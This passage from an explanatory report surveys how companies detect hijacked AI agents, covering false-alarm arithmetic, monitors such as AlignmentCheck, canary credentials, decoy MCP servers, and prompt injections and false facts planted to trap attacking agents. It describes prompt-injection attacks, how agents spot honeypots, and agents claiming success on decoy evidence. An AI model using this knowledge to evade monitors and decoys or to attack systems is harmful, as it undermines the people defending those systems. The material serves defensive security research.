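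Small departures from normal behaviour are also hard to detect. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) staged 75 login scenarios involving ordinary computer accounts, not agents. OpenSearch Anomaly Detection, a statistical product, missed 74.5% of the anomalous scenarios and 85% of the borderline ones. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged none of the 24 harmless scenarios, partly because it flagged so few scenarios of any kind. A small language model given a written description of each scenario missed only 11.8% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged two harmless cases. The set is tiny, but the results suggest that context can reveal anomalies that counts and timings don't.

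That supports the best defence of the second premise, which is that a harmful action usually departs from something, even if it follows the usual sequence of calls. The fraudulent payment differs from the supplier's record in its account number, and it differs from what the company asked the agent to do. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, checks for the second kind of difference without needing a history of the agent's earlier tasks. It gives a language model the original request and the steps taken so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves some aim other than the user's.

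Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs. Detectors trained on a different benchmark, AgentDrift, did no better than chance on the same runs, even though one of them had been nearly perfect on AgentDrift. That detector read the full text of each run and seems to have learned patterns left by the way the synthetic data were made. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs in its training data but in only 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck's result may be somewhat inflated, because Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo. A user's request may also be too vague to determine whether an action is allowed. If the request is "Clear the backlog", for example, it is unclear whether the agent may pay an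 unmatched bill.

### A million actions a day

Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector has 99% recall and flags 0.1% of harmless actions, which would be a superb result by the standards of the published research. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten harmful actions and raises about 1,000 false alerts:

precision = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

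If each alert took ten minutes to review, the company would need 21 analysts working eight-hour days to review them all. For half of the alerts to be real, it would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

Axelsson reached the same figure in a similar way. He imagined a site with about two dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, and he grouped the records into 100,000 events. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 events, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the site would get 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he expected that nobody would care about them by then. He drew on studies of operators at sites such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most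 people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The anomaly detectors he reviewed all had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his target.

His calculation slightly understates how well anomaly detection can work, as he recognised, because someone using a stolen identity may leave traces in far more than ten records. A detector can use these extra traces by scoring whole runs. If the million actions belong to 50,000 runs, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of runs raises only 50 false alerts a day. But a detector that checks each of a run's 20 actions separately, with a 0.1% chance of error each time, will flag about 2% of harmless runs, which is again about 1,000 false alerts a day.

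### False alarms measured on agents

Published false-alarm rates for agents are much higher than 0.1%. A detector by Abbasi and colleagues that combined tool names with general features had 77.1% recall and flagged 19.2% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, of which about 15 would be real. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked, 0.4% of alerts would be real.

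The kind of harmless activity affects precision about as much as the amount does. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of those that AgentDrift includes as difficult look-alikes. With 2% of runs hijacked, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were look-alikes. A company whose agents routinely install patches or open unfamiliar websites should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

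AlignmentCheck transfers well but still raises too many alerts. With the Llama judge, it flagged 17.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, which gives a precision of 9.6% if 2% of runs are hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8%, and precision rose to 32%. On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of the harmless runs, and its precision was 5.4%. A buyer who tested it on only one of these benchmarks would have little idea how it would perform on the other.

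Other measurements vary widely:

- *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports one of the better results. With its two larger judging models, its method left at least 95.8% of harmless runs unflagged on every benchmark, while its F1 for detecting agents that drifted from their role or goal stayed above 93%.
- *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested STIDE, a detector that learns short sequences of requests to the operating system. It flagged 26 of 28 clean cases. Axelsson had found that related methods came close to his target on ordinary Unix programs, whose code is fixed, so the agents' varied activity may explain much of the difference.
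- *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector that trained on 35,000 synthetic runs and then flagged 66.7% of harmless ones.

Even the best of these would burden a company with false alerts. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs a month, 20 of them harmful, flagging 4.2% of harmless runs would produce about 4,200 false alerts a month.

A detector can give harmless runs very high scores. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) examines the 14 false alarms that its detector raised in one test. Twelve scored above 0.99, so raising the threshold to review only the highest-scoring runs would have removed hardly any of them. The false alarms included ordinary web browsing, security patches, cleanup commands and log inspection, all of which also happen after a real break-in.

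A company can also wait for more evidence before responding to a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait, instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting is suitable for dealing with an intruder who spends days exploring a network, but it is less useful against an agent that can send a payment within a minute of reading the invoice, unless the company also delays the payment.

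### Requiring two detectors to agree

A second detector could in principle remove most of the false alerts. Before any alert, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alert from the first detector multiplies those odds by its recall divided by its false-positive rate, 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, which brings them to about 1 to 101. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, its alert multiplies the odds by 990 again, to nearly 10 to 1 in favour of harm, a precision of about 91%. The company would get about one false alert a day and still catch, on average, 9.8 of the ten harmful actions.

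The second factor of 990 is correct only if the first detector's false alerts are no more likely than any other harmless action to trigger the second detector. The result worsens quickly if they are, even with recall unchanged:

| Share of the first detector's false alerts that the second repeats | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 10 | 49% |
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
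| 50% | 500 | 2% |

A single harmless event often sets off several false alarms because it looks odd in several ways. When a company takes over a competitor, its invoice agent suddenly reads more records, contacts new addresses and pays unfamiliar suppliers. A detector that counts reads and one that checks destinations will both raise false alarms because of the same takeover. A model update can disturb every baseline at once. Detectors that learned from the same logs, or that rely on the same language model as a judge, may also share blind spots.

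Abbasi and colleagues' two versions of AlignmentCheck illustrate how strong the dependence can be. Their verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement is expected because both versions are often right, but if their mistakes had been independent, their published error rates would imply a kappa of only about 0.4. The higher figure is not very surprising, since the two versions used different language models but the same instructions.

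Leong tried combining two checks that seem less alike, one for the retrieval-then-send pattern and one for the recipient. The recipient check alone flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses, and the combination still flagged 45%. People often look something up and then write to an outsider in ordinary business mail, so the recipient check added little.

A company can measure how many false alerts the two detectors share before it relies on the combination. In the example, a week of harmless activity would produce about 7,000 false alerts from the first detector, and an independent second detector would repeat about seven of them. If the company's second detector repeats 700, the company should expect a precision of around 9%.

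Requiring two detectors to agree also means missing more attacks. Two independent detectors with 70% recall each would both flag only 49% of harmful actions, and an attack that either one cannot detect would never produce a joint alert. For the invoice agent, a better second check might be to call the supplier, on a number already on file, whenever the bank details change. A busy month or a new model might trigger the first alert, but neither would affect whether the supplier confirms the change.

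## Decoys and the claim that only an intruder touches them

A decoy works without a record of normal behaviour because no person or program should have a reason to use it. Any contact with it therefore raises an alert.

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service, such as a server named "payments-archive" that no application uses. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake supplier in a company's purchasing database. An agent that processes invoices looks up suppliers one at a time and should never open the fake record, because that supplier never sends an invoice. If the agent is hijacked and copies the whole table, it will read the record. A canary credential is a honeytoken in the form of a login or key, such as a cloud storage key in a configuration file, and it raises an alert when someone tries to use it.

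These decoys need different kinds of monitoring. A honeypot can report connections itself. The fake supplier works only if the database logs reads, which many databases don't do unless an administrator turns it on. With a canary credential, the service that checks the key logs the attempt, so the alert works even if a thief uses the key from another country.

*SoK*, a review of honeypots that use language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), dates honeypots to at least the 1980s. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) credits Lance Spitzner's 2003 paper on catching insiders with formalising honeytokens, which Spitzner divided into fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. In 2013 Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed "honeywords", fake passwords that a system stores next to each user's real one. A thief who steals and cracks the password file can't tell which password is real.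 With 19 fakes per user, a thief who picks one at random has a 95% chance of setting off an alert at login.

### A stolen key, step by step

Suppose that the company wants to know if anyone breaks into the server that runs its invoice agent.

1. An administrator creates a user in the company's cloud account, gives it no permissions, and issues an access key for it. The key is genuine, but its holder can't read or change any of the company's data. The administrator writes down the key's identifier and the place where it will go.
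2. The administrator puts the key in a configuration file on the server, under a name that suggests backup storage.
3. An intruder gets into the server, searches its files for keys, and copies this one. Copying it may leave no trace, and there is no alert yet.
4. The intruder tries the key, perhaps by asking the cloud provider which account it belongs to. The provider logs the key's identifier, the time, the request and the address it came from.
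5. A program that watches the provider's log recognises the identifier and looks up its location. The security team gets an alert that someone has used the key from the invoice server, often a few minutes after the attempt.

The company should plant a different decoy key in each place, because a shared key would not show which machine the intruder had searched. Even a unique key doesn't show when the intruder stole it, which may have been weeks before the alert. An intruder who copies the key but never tries it will not trigger the alert.

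A company can also use a canary credential to monitor its own agent. Cox (2025), in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, suggests putting one in the agent's standing instructions, along with a strict order never to use or reveal it. Any use of the credential would mean that the agent had disobeyed or that someone had extracted its instructions. Cox works for Tracebit, which sells canaries, and presents this as an idea but reports no test of it.

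### A decoy server in an agent's configuration

Many harnesses keep a file that lists the MCP servers an agent can use. An intruder on a developer's computer may read it to find out which other services they can reach. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser gives code for a decoy entry in that file.

The entry has a tempting name, "vault", and sits beside genuine ones. Its web address leads to a small program that imitates an MCP server. When a client connects, the program sends the security team an alert with the client's network address and the name of its software. When the client requests the list of available tools, the program sends another alert and returns two fake tools, "secrets_vault_read" and "production_db_query". If the client calls either tool, the program sends another alert that includes the inputs. In Zeltser's example,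 the inputs are a database query for users with "@admin" in their email addresses, which shows the defender what the intruder was looking for.

The fake vault tool returns a cloud key, which can be a canary credential that raises another alert if the intruder tries it. The database tool returns "Access denied. Incident logged.", which an intruder may mistake for an ordinary security control.

Zeltser treats a request for the tool list as a sign of exploration and a tool call as a sign of intent. The distinction is useful because many clients request the list automatically. Zeltser also advises cleaning the captured inputs before forwarding them, because an attacker could put an injection in them. That would be a particular risk at a company where a language model reads the alerts first.

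The decoy can cause false alarms because the company's own agent reads the same file and would connect to "vault" at the start of every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the owner can prevent this by adding the decoy to a list of disabled servers. But then an outsider who hijacks that agent through prompt injection won't trigger the decoy either, unless the agent reads the file and contacts the address by some other route. An intruder who finds the settings may also become suspicious of a disabled server called "vault".

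### The argument and what it requires

The case for decoys has three premises:

1. No legitimate process needs the decoy.
2. An intruder will come across it and make contact.
3. The company records the contact.

Defenders usually conclude that contact with a decoy means intrusion. Cox puts the idea in the defender's words: "We put this resource here, no-one should have read it". Only the claim that legitimate processes don't touch the decoy supports that conclusion, and it determines the precision of the alerts. Recall depends on whether intruders come across the decoy and whether the company records the contact. A decoy can therefore produce very reliable alerts and still miss most intrusions, so a month without alerts is only weak evidence that no one has broken in.

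Decoys avoid most of the base-rate problem because harmless activity almost never touches them. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, the detector raised about 1,000 false alerts. Suppose the company's decoys catch only three of the ten harmful actions, and harmless software touches a decoy once a day. Three of the day's four alerts would then be real, and the false-positive rate would be about one in a million, a tenth of Axelsson's target.

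A low base rate can still reduce precision. If the company has one intrusion a year and one harmless contact with the decoy a month, only one alert in 13 is real, even if the decoy catches the intrusion. But 13 alerts a year take only about two hours to review at ten minutes each. A false alert from a decoy tends to have a specific cause that someone can find and fix, such as a badly configured script, while one from a baseline may have no cause beyond ordinary variation.

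Legitimate processes sometimes touch decoys even though they don't need them. Backup software copies the configuration file that contains the canary credential. A month-end report may read every supplier in the database, including the fake one. Search indexers and vulnerability scanners contact almost everything they can reach. The company can exclude these programs from its alerts, but an intruder who takes over the backup account would then be excluded too. It can also choose a decoy that triggers only on a more deliberate action, such as a login. Backup software copies credentials but never logs in with them, so a canary credential should raise fewer false alarms than a decoy file that alerts on every read. AI agents are harder to exclude because they may open or try things without being asked.

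Whether an intruder comes across a decoy depends on how many there are and where they are. If a share *d* of the machines on a network are honeypots and an intruder contacts *k* machines at random, the chance of contacting at least one honeypot is roughly

1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ.

If 5% of the machines on a network are honeypots, an intruder who contacts ten machines at random has a 40% chance of hitting at least one, and an intruder who contacts 50 has a 92% chance. Real intruders don't choose at random, so a company can improve the odds by making its decoys look valuable or easy to attack. Decoys don't help, wherever they are placed, if the attacker has no reason to explore. The hijacked invoice agent that pays the wrong account uses only the invoice, the purchase order and the payments system, so it never touches a decoy.

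Recording contact with a decoy is harder than it sounds, because a company has to keep the log, the alert rule and the register of decoys working for years with almost no alerts to test them. It would be sensible to trigger each decoy from time to time and check that the alert arrives.

### What human attackers did

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a US government researcher, studied decoys with professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses by attacking their networks. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an early case study in which a team of three attacked a working research network four times over about 18 months. Before the first attack, nobody told the team about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines. The team aimed 83% of its exploits at the decoys because they looked vulnerable. When those exploits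 failed, the team members mostly blamed their own skills or tools. Before the last attack, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide. The team then knew what would trigger an alert, and avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network.

*The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes a much larger experiment with over 130 red-teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them. Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. In a two-by-two design, some participants' networks also contained 50 decoys, and some participants with and without decoys were warned that there might be deception. The decoys responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every exploit against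 them failed.

The table gives the average number of successful exploits that participants in each group reported, with the size of the group in brackets.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 (35) | 4.8 (28) |
| 50 decoys | 2.3 (30) | 1.9 (30) |

The direction is clear, but the exact figures may be unreliable because the paper also gives an average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups combined, which is impossible if 2.3 and 1.9 come from the same data. The decoys absorbed a lot of effort by other measures too. Participants with decoys sent 35% of their packets to them. Only six of these participants took valuable files, compared with 13 of those without decoys, although the difference in the number of files taken fell just short of statistical significance.

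Every participant with decoys triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. The first alert came after an average of about 21 minutes without the warning and 12 minutes with it. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning led people to look for the deception.

The perfect score is largely due to the set-up. Half of the machines were decoys, and a single packet to one of them counted as an alert, so an ordinary scan of the network would trigger one. On a company network, an administrator's scanning tool would do the same. An attempt to log in to a decoy is much harder to explain innocently. Of the 60 participants with decoys, 33 made such an attempt, either directly or through an exploit (22 of the 30 without the warning and 11 of the 30 with it). If only those attempts counted as alerts, recall would be 55%.

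The study measured precision even less directly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues say that decoy alerts have few false positives "by design", because no legitimate user or service would interact with a decoy. They didn't test this, and their simulated network lacked the careless users and odd configurations of a working one. The participants also had one day for a job that normally takes over half of them a week or more. They faced no live defenders and no penalty for getting caught, so a patient criminal might act less conspicuously than they did.

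The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has tried decoys in working organisations. UKAuthority reports that the centre wanted to learn how well decoys reveal existing and new intrusions, and whether attackers change their behaviour when they know decoys are widely used. The pilot involved 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. According to the published lessons, poorly configured decoys may miss threats, create false confidence or even give attackers a way in, and organisations found it hard to measure results. Infosecurity Magazine gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the pilot doesn't yet fill the gap that the Tularosa study left.

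The Centre also found that 90% of organisations would rather not advertise their decoys. Secrecy may matter less than they think, since the Tularosa participants who faced decoys and received the warning made the least progress. But the warning halved the number who tried to log in to a decoy. A vague announcement may therefore help a company that wants to slow intruders down, while a company that relies on login alerts might do better to keep its decoys secret.

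### Making a decoy believable

An intruder can recognise a carelessly made decoy by its generic contents. Zeltser notes that a fake tool called "query" looks like bait, whereas "production_db_query" sounds like a name an engineer would choose. PHANTOM, Weinberg's program, applies the same idea to honeytokens. It takes details from a profile of the organisation, including its web domain, service names, databases and cloud region, and inserts them throughout each token. In a cloud key for a sample payments company, the username becomes "payflow_payments_api_deploy", where a generic template might use "admin".

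Weinberg compared 32 PHANTOM tokens with 32 made from generic templates, covering eight types of credential and four sample organisations. A scoring program rated the believability of each token as

*B* = 0.2*S*ᵥ + 0.3*S*꜀ + 0.2*S*ₙ + 0.3*S*ₕ,

where the four components, each between 0 and 1, stand for correct format, fit with the organisation, realistic randomness and acceptance by human experts. PHANTOM tokens averaged 0.778 and the templates 0.576. The two methods were almost equal on format (0.876 and 0.842), and most of the measured advantage came from fit with the organisation (0.705 and 0.396). Three simulated scanners, which looked for signs of a fake, had an average detection probability of 13% for PHANTOM tokens and 39% for templates.

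Weinberg also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no humans took part; the program counts a token as accepted if *B* is at least 0.65. With the stated weights, the published component averages give totals of 0.83 and 0.43, which don't match the published totals, perhaps because the table replaces the original acceptance score with this pass-or-fail version. More fundamentally, the program awards points for the organisation's own names, which PHANTOM inserts by design. The test therefore shows that PHANTOM works as designed, but not that an intruder would believe its tokens.

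PHANTOM's Amazon keys have 17 characters after the prefix "AKIA", while genuine ones normally have 16. The scoring program's format check contains the same error, which suggests why outside testing is important. An intruder's key-hunting script might ignore keys of the wrong length. The keys also don't work as canary credentials, because they are random strings that the provider can't match to an account, so it won't alert the company. To get alerts, the company would need to put a genuine key without permissions inside PHANTOM's realistic surroundings, which would also correct the length.

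Cox says that people write and review fixed templates for Tracebit's canaries, and a language model chooses only details such as names, based on what else is in the customer's account. This limits the risk that a generated decoy will create a real security hole. Canary credentials probably need less disguise than honeypots, because an intruder who doubts a key usually has to try it to find out what it does, which raises the alert.

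### Honeypots with a language model behind them

A honeypot has to withstand more scrutiny because an intruder can keep sending it commands and checking the replies. A low-interaction honeypot gives a few scripted replies, so it is safe but easy to recognise. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real system, which is more convincing but could give an intruder a foothold. A language model may offer a compromise, because it can write a plausible reply to almost any command without running it.

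Bridges and colleagues examined how attackers recognise honeypots and which of the clues a model can remove. A model can generate varied files and command outputs, which helps against attackers who look for default contents. One study they cite used 20 signatures based on default replies to find over 19,000 honeypots on the internet. But a model can't hide an implausible set of open ports, reproduce the timing of a real machine, or carry out the actions it simulates. If an intruder orders the honeypot to send a file to a server the intruder controls, the model can output a success message, but no file will arrive. Attackers can be more confident that they have found a honeypot if they combine several of these clues.

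Tests of early versions gave mixed results. Bridges and colleagues cite one in which five computer science graduate students judged over 1,400 replies by GPT-3.5 and found only 52% convincing. In another, a three-week trial on the internet, attackers sent an average of 5.83 commands to the best model-generated honeypot and 2.96 to Cowrie, a conventional one. Bridges and colleagues argue that most of this research targeted the wrong attackers, because the simple bots that dominate internet traffic don't justify the cost of a model and skilled people will probably recognise the decoy. They consider AI agents the most suitable target.

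*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with honeypots that imitated 16 web applications. A language model wrote the reply to each request, using the application's specification and the conversation so far. The attackers were AI agents with a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password. They were told to stop if they couldn't succeed and to report a honeypot if they suspected one.

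The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-generated honeypots, compared with 30.7 to honeypots with scripted replies. They recognised the model-generated ones in about 24% of runs and the scripted ones far more often. One attacker, Gemini CLI, was an exception, but it also mistook many real applications for honeypots, so its suspicions were unreliable. On average, the attacking agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot.

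Slow replies remain a weakness. The median delay ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds across the five models, and the agents repeatedly gave slowness as a reason for suspicion. In a further test against Gemini CLI, Vero and colleagues cut the delay from 2.5 to 0.6 seconds by switching to a faster model, and to 0.2 seconds by also reusing stored replies. But the agent recognised the slowest version in 38% of runs and the fastest in 79%. Stored replies may not match what the attacker did earlier, and the agents often cited such inconsistencies. Telling the model to convince attackers that the application was secure increased the average number of requests to 101.9 but also raised the detection rate to 45%.

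On an internal network, the first request to a honeypot is enough to raise an alert, even if the honeypot's reply is clumsy. Later requests can show what the intruder wants, or keep it occupied while the security team withdraws its access. On the public internet, bots contact every address they can find, so a first request is weak evidence of an attack. A company with a honeypot there needs a longer exchange to tell a determined attacker from a passing scan.

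## Decoys designed for attackers that run on language models

An attacking agent reads its target's replies to decide what to do next. If it breaks into the server that runs the invoice agent, it may list the files, open a configuration file and try any login it finds there. Whoever controls the server therefore writes part of the text the model acts on. A defender can use this to plant instructions for an attacking agent, just as a hijacker plants an instruction in an invoice.

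Decoys designed for language models are meant to influence what the agent does next, whereas an ordinary canary credential does nothing until someone uses it. Some of these decoys expose the agent by prompting an action that raises an alert. Others delay the agent, which gives the security team time to respond and makes the attack more expensive. Still others divert it from real assets to fake ones. These purposes overlap, since an agent that spends an hour in a fake file system has also revealed itself.

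### A file system without an end

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, one of the first systems of this kind. Mantis runs beside the real services on a machine and offers a decoy that looks easy to break into, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an agent logs in, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the server's reply. Waiting for the login makes it less likely that a harmless visitor will receive the injection. Pasquini and colleagues found that it also makes the injection more effective, because an agent is easier to steer once its attack has made some progress. Congratulating the agent and suggesting a next step worked better than ordering it to ignore its instructions. Formatting codes hide the injection from people who view the reply in a terminal or browser.

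In the delaying version, the injection sends the agent to a second file server to look for nonexistent data that it supposedly needs. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more subfolders with names such as "db_backups", so the search can go on forever. Mantis can also return thousands of folders at a time, which increases the attacker's costs because the model has to process every name.

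Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking programs, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice machines rated "very easy". An agent counted as trapped if it was still in the fake file system when it reached its limit of 30 rounds. The published results for this version add up to 143 trapped agents in 150 runs, and five agents broke into the real service. Without Mantis, agents broke into it in 134 of 150 runs. Easy machines make the test harder for the decoy, because an agent can find the real weakness before it notices the decoy.

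The models were from 2024, however, and vendors have since trained newer ones to resist prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to identify the model behind an attack, states that agents are getting better at detecting and rejecting injected instructions. This helps protect a company's own agents, but it weakens any defence that needs the attacker's agent to obey an injection.

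A few designs, including another version of Mantis, run code on the attacker's machine. This may be illegal even in response to an attack, and the machine may belong to another victim. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues consider such designs unsuitable for general use because they can amount to hacking back.

### False facts instead of orders

A defender can also influence an agent without giving it orders. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes six strategies made up of 15 techniques, most of which don't rely on prompt injection.

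| Strategy | Example | Purpose of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the agent's perception | A log entry claiming that an update fixed every known flaw | Make it give up |
| Divert its attention | Log entries pointing to a series of other machines | Delay it |
| Plant specialised lures | A password that language models copy differently from people | Expose it |
| Corrupt the model's reasoning | Three files that refer to each other in a loop | Trap it |
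| Manipulate its role | A notice forbidding security testing on the machine | Make it refuse to continue |
| Make it run code | A script on the company's own server that supposedly turns off security software but raises an alert | Expose it |

Only one of the 15 techniques, changing the agent's role or objectives, requires an injection. An injection is text instructing a model to depart from its existing instructions, and a vendor can train the model to recognise and reject such text. A false fact instead exploits the instructions the agent already has. If a log lists an old version of an encryption library with a famous flaw, trying to exploit that flaw is a reasonable step for an agent instructed to break in. To resist the decoy, the agent would have to treat what it reads on the target as unreliable, but most of its useful information comes from there.

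In one experiment, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put 249 messages into 17 kinds of text that an attacker might read, such as filenames and web pages. The messages had their intended effect 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. Wrapping them in a prompt injection generally made them less effective, often because the model or the vendor's safeguards recognised the manipulation. The researchers defined success generously, counting a false fact as effective if the agent added it to its notes, even if the attack might still have succeeded.

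Filling the attacker's notes with false leads can affect the attack. PentestGPT, a program that uses a language model to find and exploit weaknesses, keeps a list of possible tasks. When the list contained little except a working login, PentestGPT always chose the login. After the researchers added about 60 irrelevant tasks, it chose the login only about 20% of the time.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested complete attacks on 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times with ten planted items and three times without. It never gained initial access with the items in place, so the paper claims a 100% success rate for the defence. But on four of the machines, it never gained initial access without the items either. On the other seven, it gained initial access in 14 of 21 undefended runs and none of the 21 defended ones. This is a large effect, but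 it comes from one model and one harness, and the harness kept every lead without checking whether it was genuine.

An attacker who knows about the planted texts can warn the agent. A prompt describing the techniques reduced their success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of harmless texts, which would make it nearly useless as an attacker. A combination of several filters was more practical. It reduced the success rate to 14% and rejected 25% of harmless texts. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that an agent which met ten traps would still fall for at least one with probability

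1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

This assumes that the traps work independently. An agent that detects one false log entry will probably detect similar ones, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected these weaknesses to persist in later models because they arise from the way language models work. A later test suggests otherwise, at least for texts planted in advance. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 items based on the six strategies in 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from publicly known flaws. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 attack the applications. Out of 60 pairs of model and application, the agents succeeded in 29 without any defence and in 29 with the planted items. They ignored six of the items because these did not fit what they were trying, and gave up on another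 five after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents already had a working attack. Wang and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were promoting an alternative, but the benchmark's own evaluator decided whether each attack had succeeded.

A planted falsehood can also mislead the company's own agents. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues recommend planting the texts in places where they won't confuse staff, such as web page comments and unused settings, but a harmless agent may read those too. If a maintenance agent finds a false log entry about an update that fixed every known flaw, it might skip a real update. Mantis is safer in this respect because it sends misleading text only to visitors that have entered a decoy.

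### Decoys that grow during the attack

The planted items were easy to dismiss because they were not connected to anything. An agent could try a fake login, see it fail and return to the real application. Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative, AgentSnare, which gives the agent a login that works.

1. A program in front of the web application mentions a maintenance login in places that attackers routinely check, such as page comments. It leaves the application itself unchanged.
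2. The agent logs in and reaches a fake computer. When it tries to open a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one to suit its search. A settings file might contain a database address and an account name.
3. A conventional program checks the new file for contradictions with what the agent has already seen. If it finds none, it adds the file's facts to a ledger and uses the ledger to answer later commands. The address and account will therefore still be there when the agent looks for them.

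Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed several decoys, and the researchers' program selected the one that did most to keep a simulated attacker exploring. They then compared AgentSnare with two other honeypots that agents reached through the same maintenance login. Cowrie gives scripted replies, while HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt them. Each agent had three attempts at each application.

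| Defence | Pairs exploited, out of 60 | Share of the agents' tool calls sent to the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 planted items | 29 | – |
| Cowrie | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

AgentSnare also affected what the agents reported. They claimed 724 times to have completed the task, and 648 of those claims relied on evidence from the decoy. A criminal who trusted such a claim would believe the attack had worked.

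The ledger probably accounts for part of this. In a separate test, an attacker exploited six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. It exploited four when a larger model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the decoy's replies one at a time. Adding the fake computer and its ledger reduced this to one, and the complete AgentSnare system, with its smaller trained model, reduced it to none. AgentSnare's median delay is about 0.16 seconds per command, so it largely avoids the slow replies that made agents suspicious of Vero and colleagues' honeypots.

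An attacker who expects decoys may still be harder to divert. In an example from Cox, Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its judgement about a possible target after being reminded that there might be a honeypot. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, an attacking agent that looks for signs of honeypots. Running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited three applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare. It was more careful about what it reported, relying on decoy evidence for 77.6% of its claims, compared with 96.5% for the agent that had no warning. AgentSnare's result is encouraging but weak evidence, because Rouxii exploited only three applications without it.

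A bigger limitation is that the real application stays vulnerable and within reach. Every run ended after at most 200 tool calls, and about half of the calls didn't go to the decoy. An attacker with more time could leave the decoy and return to the real application. AgentSnare is therefore most useful if someone responds to the alert while the agent is still exploring.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) got much less impressive results with *AgentTrap*, which adds fake web addresses that ordinary users have no reason to visit. When an agent visits one, a language model writes replies that build on the agent's earlier requests and on the state of the real application. The first replies reveal little, but later ones show stronger signs of a weakness if the agent keeps probing. Finally, AgentTrap asks for the agent's API key, the credential the agent uses to pay for its model, as if the attack required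 it.

Eight attacking agents, each running on two different models, attacked one test application three times per model. They succeeded in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence and 38 of 48 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. CAI and PentestAgent accounted for six of the eight lost successes, while four other agents succeeded every time. Only CAI and PentestAgent handed over their keys, in nine of the 48 runs (18.8%). The Claude models behind three other agents recognised the request for keys as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Another agent, Strix, kept its key where its attack tools could not reach it. A captured key might help a model vendor find the account behind an attack, but the attacker may have stolen the key from someone else.

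The difference between AgentSnare and AgentTrap may be partly due to their targets. AgentTrap's test application had one flaw that almost every undefended agent could exploit, so visiting the trap rarely stopped an agent from finding the flaw. AgentSnare's applications were harder, and just under half of the pairs were exploited when there was no defence. Pasquini and colleagues also report that Mantis worked better on machines that were harder to break into. Diversion may therefore give the least protection to the applications that are easiest to exploit.

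### Moving the attacker to a copy

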